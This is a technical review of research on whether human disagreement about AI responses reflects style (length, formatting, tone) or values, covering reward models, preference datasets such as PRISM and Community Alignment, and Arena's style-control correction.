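# Whether learned axes of preference variation are mostly about style

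## Preference data and three meanings of an axis of variation

People who compare two AI responses to the same prompt often disagree about which is better. An axis of preference variation is a direction along which their tastes differ, such as from short answers to long ones or from secular advice to religious advice. Several research groups now learn such axes from large records of people's choices instead of listing them beforehand. It is an open question whether these axes mostly concern style (such as length, formatting and tone) or substantive values (views about what is good, right or important).

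Whether learned axes are mostly about style affects what it means for an AI system to adapt to its user. Giving one person bullet points and another paragraphs is roughly what a settings menu could do, whereas adapting to moral or political outlook means giving people different advice about how to live. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, warn that blind personalisation can lead users into echo chambers. They propose that developers personalise only selected features, and they count the choice between paragraphs and lists as low-risk.

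Adapting to users can give them responses they prefer, even without information about their morals. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, simulated a service that picks one of ten models' responses to each prompt. Simulated users preferred its pick to the best single model's response 54% of the time when the service used only the prompt, and 65% of the time when it also used their tastes. Those tastes concerned accuracy, thirteen features of the response such as length, tables and tone, and three attributes of the model that wrote it.

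### How choices become scores

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two candidate responses and a record of which response a person chose. An annotator is anyone whose choices appear in the data, whether a paid rater, a survey participant or a visitor to a public leaderboard.

Preference data is collected in several ways. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with such data, shows an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a rater converses with a model and chooses between two replies. Some projects also ask raters how strong their preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, and then reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Arena, a public website for comparing models, shows visitors two replies to their prompt from anonymous models picked at random. Visitors can vote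 for either reply, declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin and colleagues analysed 128,317 Arena comparisons, of which 17% ended in a tie and 15% in a rejection of both.

Every such choice is relative to the alternative shown. Lambert points out that the chosen response may itself be wrong, just less wrong than the other. A preference pair therefore carries information only about how its two responses differ.

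Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. They start from a language model, which represents any text as a long list of numbers called an embedding. They add a small final layer that converts the embedding of a prompt and response into a single score, and adjust the whole model until the responses that people chose tend to score higher. Developers can then use the reward model to score a chatbot's new responses and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones more often.

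The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, which gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. During training, each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so choices the model gave a lower probability change the scores more.

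This formula has no term for the person choosing. If 70% of all choices favour A, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.85, whether every annotator picks A seven times in ten or seven annotators in ten always pick A and the other three always pick B. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that standard reward models favour one response about as firmly when annotators disagree as when they agree. According to Lambert, chatbots become more verbose because training matches them to the average preference of many annotators, which not every user shares.

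The final layer of a reward model computes a response's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. The weights define a direction, and responses further along it score higher. An axis is any direction of this kind, either in the space of embeddings or in a simpler space whose coordinates are named features such as word count. To compare two responses, researchers subtract one embedding from the other and measure how far the difference extends along the axis. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers and gives each person their own direction, built from a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation.

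### Three annotators and two features

A small invented example shows why "the main axis" can mean three different things. The prompt, "I'm struggling with a loss," comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). One possible reply wishes the user strength from their faith, and another reminds the user that healing takes time. Replies can also be long or short. Three annotators, Ada, Ben and Cleo, judge them. Each weight in the table is how much a property adds to that annotator's score for a reply.

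| | Longer reply | Religious advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Cleo | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.64 |

When two replies give the same advice and one is longer, each annotator picks the longer one 73% of the time. When the replies are equally long and one is religious, Ada picks the religious reply 88% of the time, Ben 12% and Cleo 57%. Averaged over the three, the religious reply wins 52% of the time, which looks like indifference.

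The average preference for a feature is its effect on choices, averaged over all annotators. It is large for length and close to zero for religious advice. The spread between annotators is how much that effect varies from person to person. It is zero for length and large for religious advice. A reward model that uses only the averages mispredicts individual choices when the two features conflict. Given a long secular reply and a short religious one, it predicts a 71% chance that any given annotator will choose the long secular reply, but Ben would choose it 95% of the time and Ada 27%.

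Movva and colleagues estimate both quantities from real choices with a single formula:

P(A over B) = σ(α + β_a · z + γ · ℓ).

Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Each annotator a has a weight β_a, and the formula assumes that these weights follow a bell curve with mean β, the average preference, and standard deviation τ. When β is small and τ is large, as with religious advice in the table, some annotators prefer more of the feature and others prefer less.

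Users can differ widely on a matter of style, as they do on the question of values in the invented case. In the Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that emoji have an average effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.99 across users. If the effects follow a normal distribution, 46% of users prefer responses without emoji. For length, the average is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so only 9% prefer shorter answers.

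Response variation is how the candidate responses differ from each other before anyone votes. Imagine that every reply Ada, Ben and Cleo see is secular, and that the replies differ only in length. The religious difference is then zero in every pair, so it has no effect on anyone's choices, whatever weight they give it, and Ada's choices look just like Ben's. Ada and Ben still disagree as much as before, but no statistical method could recover their disagreement from these data. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing preference datasets have a version of this problem. In the example, a method that uses only the responses, and no votes, would report length as the main axis.

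Length can be the main way responses differ, and also what annotators like most on average, without explaining why annotators disagree with each other. Evidence about how responses vary or what people prefer on average is therefore not enough to establish how people's preferences differ, and studies of "preference axes" do not always make clear which of the three they measured.

### What counts as style

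*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021), a survey of software that rewrites text in a different style, describes content as what a text conveys and style as how it conveys it. If the two are separate, a writer can change one without changing the other. This suggests counting a property as a style feature if someone could change it while everything the response asserts, recommends or agrees to do stays the same, as with bullet points. A value feature expresses a stand on what is good, right or important, as religious or secular advice does.

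A feature can concern content rather than style without concerning values. Correcting a wrong date or recommending a cheap hotel instead of an expensive one changes what a response asserts, but neither has to involve a moral or political stand. Evidence that people disagree about content is therefore not enough to show that they disagree about values.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built artificial preference pairs on much the same distinction. They define values as moral and cultural beliefs, and style as characteristics of communication such as tone and verbosity. They had a language model write replies with opposite stances on statements from an international survey of values, then rewrite each reply to vary its verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Human checkers judged 98.6% of the samples they saw to be valid. Careful rewriting can evidently hold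 a stance fixed while these four properties change. The properties often vary together in ordinary chatbot responses, which are not controlled in this way.

Schoch, Du and Ji (2021), in *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, describe two ways the separation of style from content can fail. In content entanglement, a change of style adds or removes details. For example, a medical text rewritten for lay readers tends to lose some of the expert version's details. In meaning entanglement, the details stay but the meaning changes, as when a rewriter turns a negative review into a positive one. Borderline features, which can fall on either side of the test depending on the case, tend to show one of these two kinds of entanglement.

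Length is the most familiar of them. Lambert shows a model's answers to the same question before and after training on preferences. The later answer gives similar information with more lists, bold labels and words, so most of the change is style. But a travel answer that is longer because it names three more hotels also adds content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) formalizes this distinction by splitting the quality of a response into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which generally grows with it. Someone who keeps choosing long answers may like the length itself or the added information, and we can't tell which from a word count.

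Hedging can also be a matter of style or of substance. "You might perhaps try restarting it" and "Restart it" give the same advice in different tones. But "The mole is probably harmless" and "The mole is harmless" are different claims, and a doctor who is 80% sure can honestly make only the first. Fradkin and colleagues count hedging as part of response style and measure accuracy separately, while Ghate and colleagues treat confidence as style. Both choices are workable, but either can classify a disagreement about honesty as one about style.

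Whether warmth is style depends largely on what the kind words say. Sympathy is style when a reply opens with it and then gives the same advice a brisk reply would have given. But telling a user who has just walked out on a friend that they did nothing wrong is a moral judgment, however soothing the tone.

Refusal fails the test for style because it changes what the model will do for the user, but it doesn't always express a value. Declining to explain how to pick a lock reflects a judgment about harm, while declining because an attachment won't open does not. Two refusals of the same request may also differ only in courtesy, which is a difference in style. *Diverging Preferences* classifies the reasons annotators disagree and lists refusals separately from response style, which covers verbosity, format, complexity and aesthetic taste.

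These decisions can change a study's main result. For example, a hypothetical study might find a spread of 0.8 for bullet points, 0.7 for religious advice, 0.6 for added detail and 0.5 for hedging. If responses vary equally and independently in all four features, each feature contributes to disagreement in proportion to the square of its spread. Bullet points then account for 37% of the disagreement, religious advice for 28%, and added detail and hedging together for 35%. The share attributed to style is therefore 72% if added detail and hedging count as style, but 37% if they count as substance.

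The evidence bears on four possible answers to the question of whether learned axes are mostly about style, and more than one of them may be true at once:

- People differ mainly in style.
- Style dominates the learned axes because the responses on offer differ mainly in style.
- The data reveal little stable individual difference of any kind.
- Style and substance cannot be cleanly separated.

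## Which differences the candidate responses contain

As the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo showed, people's choices can't reveal a difference in taste if the replies never differ in the relevant feature. If every reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, neither more votes nor a larger reward model will show who would have preferred a religious one. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure how often ordinary replies leave out a value altogether.

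A feature's weight is nearly as hard to estimate when few pairs differ in that feature as when none do. For an annotator who is close to indifferent, the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of pairs whose replies differ by one unit in the feature. Twenty such pairs give an error of about 0.45. If only two of the twenty pairs contrast a religious reply with a secular one, the error for that feature is about 1.4, nearly as large as the spread of 1.64 among Ada, Ben and Cleo.

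The feature also has to vary separately from other features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reproduces a pair in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source, in a 33-word reply that the annotator preferred. The choice could reflect accuracy, length or caution, and we can only tell which from pairs where these vary separately.

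### The PRISM dataset

That pair comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to find disagreement about values. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held six conversations each: two about anything they liked, two about something that represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

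Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, replied to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then gave two replies at each later turn, which the participant also rated. The 8,011 conversations contain 68,371 rated replies, and researchers can turn the ratings into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated reply as the chosen one.

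All of the effort to bring out values in PRISM went into the prompts. The replies were whatever the models produced, and a controversial question can easily get four answers with the same outlook. At later turns, both replies came from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found them more alike in style and content than the opening replies, with smaller gaps between their ratings. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with Community Alignment and found that PRISM's replies differ more in style, tone and refusal, while Community Alignment's differ more in topic and values.

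PRISM also restricts length, an important part of style. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not tire. Participants who love long, thorough answers never saw one, so a weak effect of length in PRISM is poor evidence that people care little about length. Replies still varied somewhat in length, as the two-word answer about Zuma shows. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings, and the models became more verbose.

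### Two value dimensions and a survey of 15,000 people

To find out which values ordinary replies leave out, Zhang and colleagues needed a description of value differences that did not itself come from chatbot data. They took one from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who had applied factor analysis to answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scales that account for the correlations among many answers. The questions covered matters such as the importance of God in the respondent's life, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. Two scales emerged:

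- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** The traditional end stresses religion, family ties and deference to authority. The secular-rational end gives these less weight and stresses reason and individual autonomy.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** The survival end stresses economic and physical security and goes with low trust of outsiders. The self-expression end stresses tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

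Zhang and colleagues first ran a pilot study to test whether the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which are built from questions on topics such as God and abortion, matter when people ask a chatbot for things like travel tips. It included about 200 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants judged replies to ten prompts and wrote the replies they would have liked to four more. The researchers coded these texts for the values behind them. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions distinguished people's preferences better than the other two candidates, views on gender roles and individualism versus collectivism.

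For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as how to make a budget or how the universe began. For each prompt, they asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for short replies with different perspectives on a value dimension, then hand-picked one from each end of the dimension and one balanced reply. They added the model's default answer as a fourth option. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose a favourite from the four replies to each.

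About 70% of the reply sets concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each dimension was their average score. In all five countries, positions clustered around the balanced midpoint, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants. The countries looked much alike, although Inglehart and Welzel's scales account for large differences between countries in the original poll. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

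Some of the scatter between individuals is chance, however. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts were on the two dimensions, so a typical American contributed five or six usable choices, or fewer than three per dimension. If everyone had the same tastes and chose at random among the three remaining replies, averages of three choices would still have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, enough to put people in every quadrant. The survey is good evidence that the replies at each end of each scale appeal to some people in every country, but weaker evidence about how consistently any one person leans to one end.

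### How 21 models answered the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues then gave the prompts to 21 language models from several companies and let them answer freely. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on. Its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' minimum on both dimensions. This figure compares people's average positions with the models' range, and doesn't measure how many of the models' answers people would like. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

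People's scores are scattered and models' scores are tightly grouped partly because of averaging. Each model's score covers all the prompts on a dimension, while each person's covers only a handful, so people's scores would vary more even if people were just as consistent as the models. But averaging cannot explain why the models' scores fall so far to one side. A second measurement avoids the averaging problem.

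That measurement, coverage, is the share of reply sets in which at least one of four candidates expresses a given value. Preference datasets usually get their candidates by temperature sampling, in which a model answers the same prompt several times and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks each word. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets made this way contained a traditional reply and 30% contained a survival reply. In the 85% of sets without a traditional reply, voters could not have expressed a preference for a traditional answer over a secular one.

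Drawing more replies is an inefficient way to raise coverage. If every reply had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% coverage from four replies would imply a chance of about 4% per reply, and reaching 60% coverage would take about 23 replies. Raising the temperature isn't reliable either. Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature and coverage, which suggests that a model can vary its wording a great deal while expressing the same outlook.

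Other researchers have looked for the same uniformity outside values. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers, even when no single answer is correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the main results. The original paper reported that replies to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters, but four kinds of analysis contradicted this. It also measured similarity against replies to unrelated prompts, which makes answers look more uniform because any two answers to the same question share a subject. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this comparison accounts for much of the reported uniformity, though not all of it, and they leave open whether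 the hivemind is real.

Their criticism has little effect on the coverage figures, which count the values that replies express and do not depend on how similar the replies are overall. But it is a reason to be cautious about the broader claim that models all answer alike. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting alone, the remedy Zhang and colleagues had adopted, reliably makes replies more diverse.

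### Negatively correlated sampling

Temperature sampling draws each response independently. In negatively correlated sampling, having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues do this with a single instruction, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," followed by a request to mark where each response begins.

A single model receives the instruction along with the user's prompt and writes all four replies in one pass. Because the earlier replies are in its context, it can make the later ones different. Software then splits the text at the markers, and annotators choose among the four replies as usual.

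When given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o produced four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" under temperature sampling. Under the new instruction, one reply defended slowing down as valuable in itself, while another suggested taking five minutes to begin the task. An annotator's choice between those two reveals something about their attitudes to work and rest. Over the 60 survey prompts, average coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

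Zhang and colleagues next tested whether better coverage makes values easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM (5,463 for training and 608 for testing) and prepared three sets of candidate replies: temperature samples from Llama, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama. In each run, GPT-4o simulated annotators who always chose the reply that best expressed one particular value out of the four. When GPT-4o found no difference between replies, the software picked a winner at random, so the recorded choices are mostly noise where all the candidates express similar values.

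The researchers then tried to move two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, towards the chosen value by four methods:

- Prompt steering shows the model ten examples of chosen replies and leaves its weights unchanged.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the chosen replies.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones.
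- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write new replies and rewards those that the judge prefers to a reply from the dataset.

The same GPT-4o judge decided whether the adapted model's reply or the original's better expressed the value, and the measure of success was the adapted model's win rate. A win rate of 50% means no change. The table gives the results for the smaller model after DPO.

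| Value the judge favoured | Temperature samples from Llama | Original PRISM replies | Negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across four values, four methods and two models, the negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values. These samples came from one model given the right instruction, and they were generally better training data than responses from 21 models without that instruction.

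Zhang and colleagues say the methods fail on ordinary samples, which is a little too strong. Training on the original PRISM replies moved the models towards survival values in 60 to 65% of comparisons, whichever of the three kinds of training was used, so those replies contain some usable contrast. When that contrast is scarce, a method may pick up other behaviour instead. Under GRPO with ordinary samples, models trained towards traditional or survival values tended to collapse into refusals unless the researchers kept them close to the original model, and some answered "no" to almost everything.

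Because GPT-4o chose replies based only on values, the experiment doesn't measure how much weight real people give to values. It shows that even a perfectly consistent preference for certain values mostly disappears from the data when the replies don't differ in those values.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used negatively correlated sampling with real annotators. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, collected in two waves during 2025. In each comparison, a person chose one of four replies, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the replies. In the first turn of a conversation, it wrote three replies under the diversity instruction, and the fourth was a default answer. In later turns, it wrote all four under the instruction.

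Two features of the design help researchers study individual taste. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. And at least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare people who faced the same choice. In PRISM every participant wrote their own prompts, so two people's ratings may differ only because they asked about different things. Even so, Eldagla and colleagues found that adding personal terms to a model of shared taste gave no reliable gain in either dataset.

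The value contrasts in Community Alignment are milder than its purpose might suggest. Llama also wrote the prompts that the researchers supplied, and was instructed to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. These prompts covered topics like professional writing, travel and productivity. Annotators could raise more contentious topics in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to talk about something that represented their values.

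### How the choice of replies shapes the disagreement

In both the survey and the dataset, people could choose between different values, and they chose differently. This doesn't show that values divide people more than style does, because the researchers selected or requested the replies for their differences in values.

The share of disagreement due to style can change with the dataset even when the people stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, people's weights have a spread of 0.8 for bullet points and 0.7 for religious advice. A feature's contribution to disagreement is roughly the square of its spread multiplied by the share of pairs that differ in it. In an ordinary dataset, half the pairs might differ in bullet points and 5% in religious advice. Bullet points then contribute 0.32 and religious advice 0.025, so style accounts for 93% of the disagreement. In a dataset built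 for diverse values, 10% of pairs might differ in bullet points and 60% in religious advice. The contributions become 0.064 and 0.294, and the share due to style falls to 18%.

The two percentages apply to different sets of replies. The first describes what divides users over the replies they currently get, which a company adapting today's chatbots would want to know. The second describes what would divide them if models offered a wider range of outlooks. A claim that preference axes are mostly about style, or mostly about values, therefore needs to specify the mix of replies it applies to.

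The survey replies also differ in more than values. On how mitochondria became part of human cells, the traditional reply credits a "divine hand" in ornate prose, while the secular-rational reply explains that early cells engulfed bacteria about 1.5 billion years ago. A religious biology student might well choose the second because it answers the question. For changing a flat tyre, the survival reply promises a step-by-step guide but doesn't give one, the self-expression reply recommends the job as a meditative process, and only the default reply explains what to do with the lug nuts and the jack. People may have chosen the default so often partly because it was more useful in this way.

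Other items better separate values from style. On how an unmarried couple should handle money, one reply recommends separate finances and another recommends pooling everything, in nearly the same form and at similar length. But that item belongs to the individualism dimension, which the main analysis leaves out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged replies on grounds other than the intended values. The best evidence that values influenced preferences comes from the pilot study, in which people wrote their own preferred replies, but its samples were small and unrepresentative.

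The instructions for Community Alignment were to rank replies by how well they fit the annotator's "personal preferences, values, and interests". This wording may also lead annotators to think more about outlook, and less about formatting, than someone using a chatbot at work would.

*PLURAL* (2026) goes further in selecting for value differences. It starts from the answers that people in 20 countries gave to an international values survey. Language models turn each respondent's answers into prompts, each with one reply that fits the answers and one that doesn't. Three models write the replies, to vary the style. Such data can train a model to recognise value differences, but the respondents never chose between the replies, so their tastes in style could not affect the data. The approach also assumes that survey answers carry over to conversations with a chatbot. The similarity between countries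 in the survey by Zhang and colleagues is a reason to doubt that they carry over fully, at least for everyday prompts.

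## The average preference for length and formatting

The simplest way to analyze people's choices between responses is to compute which features the winning responses tend to have. Since 2023, several groups have found that longer and more heavily formatted responses win more often. Reward models and language models used as judges often show the same preference more strongly than people do.

### Length in reward models and automatic judges

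In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three datasets of preference pairs. In the first, human annotators compared answers to general questions, and always picking the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of their choices, only a little better than chance. The same rule would have matched 59.6% of preferences in the second dataset, which came from the technical forum Stack Exchange and counted the answer with more upvotes as preferred. It would have matched 63.1% in the third, where a language model had deliberately written one helpful and one unhelpful reply.

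The reward models trained on these data depended on length far more than the choices in the data did. Among eight responses to the same general question, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72. The models learned little from most pairs and still gave the two responses similar scores after training. Their confident predictions mostly followed length, and when a confident prediction was wrong, it had usually favoured the longer response.

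Singhal and colleagues then trained chatbots to maximise these scores. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Length contributed to the improvement in score on all three datasets, but to different degrees. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement remained for the general questions, 53% for the technical answers and 27% for the third dataset.

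They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models used as annotators preferred the resulting answers to the original chatbot's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores. Length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot produced even longer text but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training towards a target length also made the answers more descriptive.

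Automatic benchmarks had a similar problem. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, which scores 50% against itself. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that telling the baseline model to be as detailed as possible raised its score to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9%.

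They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length difference to zero and recomputed the win rate. With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's ranking from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet correct for length, so the improvement suggests that the automatic judge had favoured long answers more than people did. This evidence is modest, because a gain of this size could arise by chance about 7% of the time.

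### Bold text, lists and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025; not the Community Alignment team) extended the question from length to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They counted features in the chosen and rejected responses of several datasets. The table compares about 50,000 votes by Arena visitors with GPT-4's judgments in AlpacaEval.

| | Arena visitors: chosen | Arena visitors: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
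|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Responses with bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Responses with lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Responses with emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

In both columns, chosen responses are longer and more formatted than rejected ones, and the gaps in length and bold text are larger for GPT-4. AlpacaEval's design may explain part of this difference. One response in every pair comes from the same baseline model, so if that model wins often and uses a lot of bold text, bold text will seem to be preferred.

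Counts like these can't separate the effect of formatting from that of other differences between two responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues therefore took responses that contained a feature, removed only that feature, and had several reward models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. A model with no preference about formatting would pick the formatted version about half the time. FsfairX, a reward model built on the Bradley-Terry rule, picked the version with bold text 95.5% of the time, the version with lists 68.5% of the time, and the version with emoji only 15% of the time. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 89.5% for bold text, 75.8% for lists and 86.8% for emoji. Because the content of each pair was the same, these preferences are about style alone. The researchers did not show the pairs to people, so the results cover only models' preferences.

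Very little data is enough to create a preference for formatting. In one experiment, researchers removed every response with bold text or lists from a training set, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version was preferred.

| Pairs added, as a share of the training set | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
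| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500. So few are probably enough because the added pairs differ only in formatting and all point the same way, and no other pair contains the formatting. A strong direction for bold text in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that many annotators cared about it.

Training a chatbot on such a reward model enlarges the effect, because adding bold text is easier than improving an answer. In the experiments, chatbots used more bold text and lists after training, and the increase was largest when the reward model kept scoring the chatbot's newest responses. Such training can also change how responses vary in later datasets, because their candidate responses come from chatbots trained this way.

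### How style control works

On leaderboards that rank models by votes, a model may be winning votes through its formatting. In August 2024, Arena (then called Chatbot Arena) introduced a correction called style control. *Does style matter?*, by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, describes the method.

The starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, with one score β for each chatbot instead of one for each response:

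P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B).

A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes. In the row for a vote between chatbots A and B, A's column contains +1, B's column contains −1 and every other chatbot's column contains 0. If A tends to write long answers and voters like long answers, that advantage becomes part of A's score, β_A.

The next step is to measure how the two responses differ in style. LMSYS counted tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, it divided the difference between the responses by their sum:

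d = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B).

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give d = 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give d = 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescaled each d so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all votes. Calling the rescaled differences z, the full model is

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + …).

The regression estimates the chatbots' scores β and the style coefficients γ together. The two can be separated because the same chatbots are compared many times, and the longer answer doesn't always come from the same one. The style-controlled ranking uses only β, which predicts which chatbot would win if the two responses had the same length and formatting.

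A coefficient gives the change in the log odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. LMSYS estimated 0.249 for length. If chatbots A and B are equally strong and A's response is one standard deviation longer, the odds that A wins are e^0.249 = 1.28 to 1, a probability of 1.28 / 2.28 = 56%. If B is stronger and would win 60% of the time at equal length, its advantage in log odds is 0.405. A's extra length reduces this to 0.156, so B wins 54% of the time. On the rating scale that leaderboards commonly use, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, 0.249 is about 43 points.

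The other coefficients were small, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, they rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056. Longer answers contain more formatting, so without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients include some of length's effect. The formula may also understate the effect of formatting, because one piece of bold text against none gives d = 1, the same as thirty pieces against none.

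Even these modest effects changed some chatbots' rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### Sentiment control and Arena's current ranking

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji count and response tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each chatbot's tone into five classes, with instructions to ignore how positive or negative the subject was. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into a win rate between equally strong chatbots.

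| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate for one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 50.4% |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 49.9% |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | 49.9% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 48.9% |

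Length again matters more than anything else. Tone looks more important in the raw votes, where very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but those figures don't control for length or for which chatbot wrote the response. Very negative responses beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because some users ask to be roasted and vote for the chatbot that does it. If so, the tone is part of doing what the user asked, and "style" is a poor label for it.

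The correction lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) mentions concerns about that version's verbose, emoji-heavy style on Arena. Since the average effect of emoji was close to zero, emoji alone are unlikely to have won it many votes.

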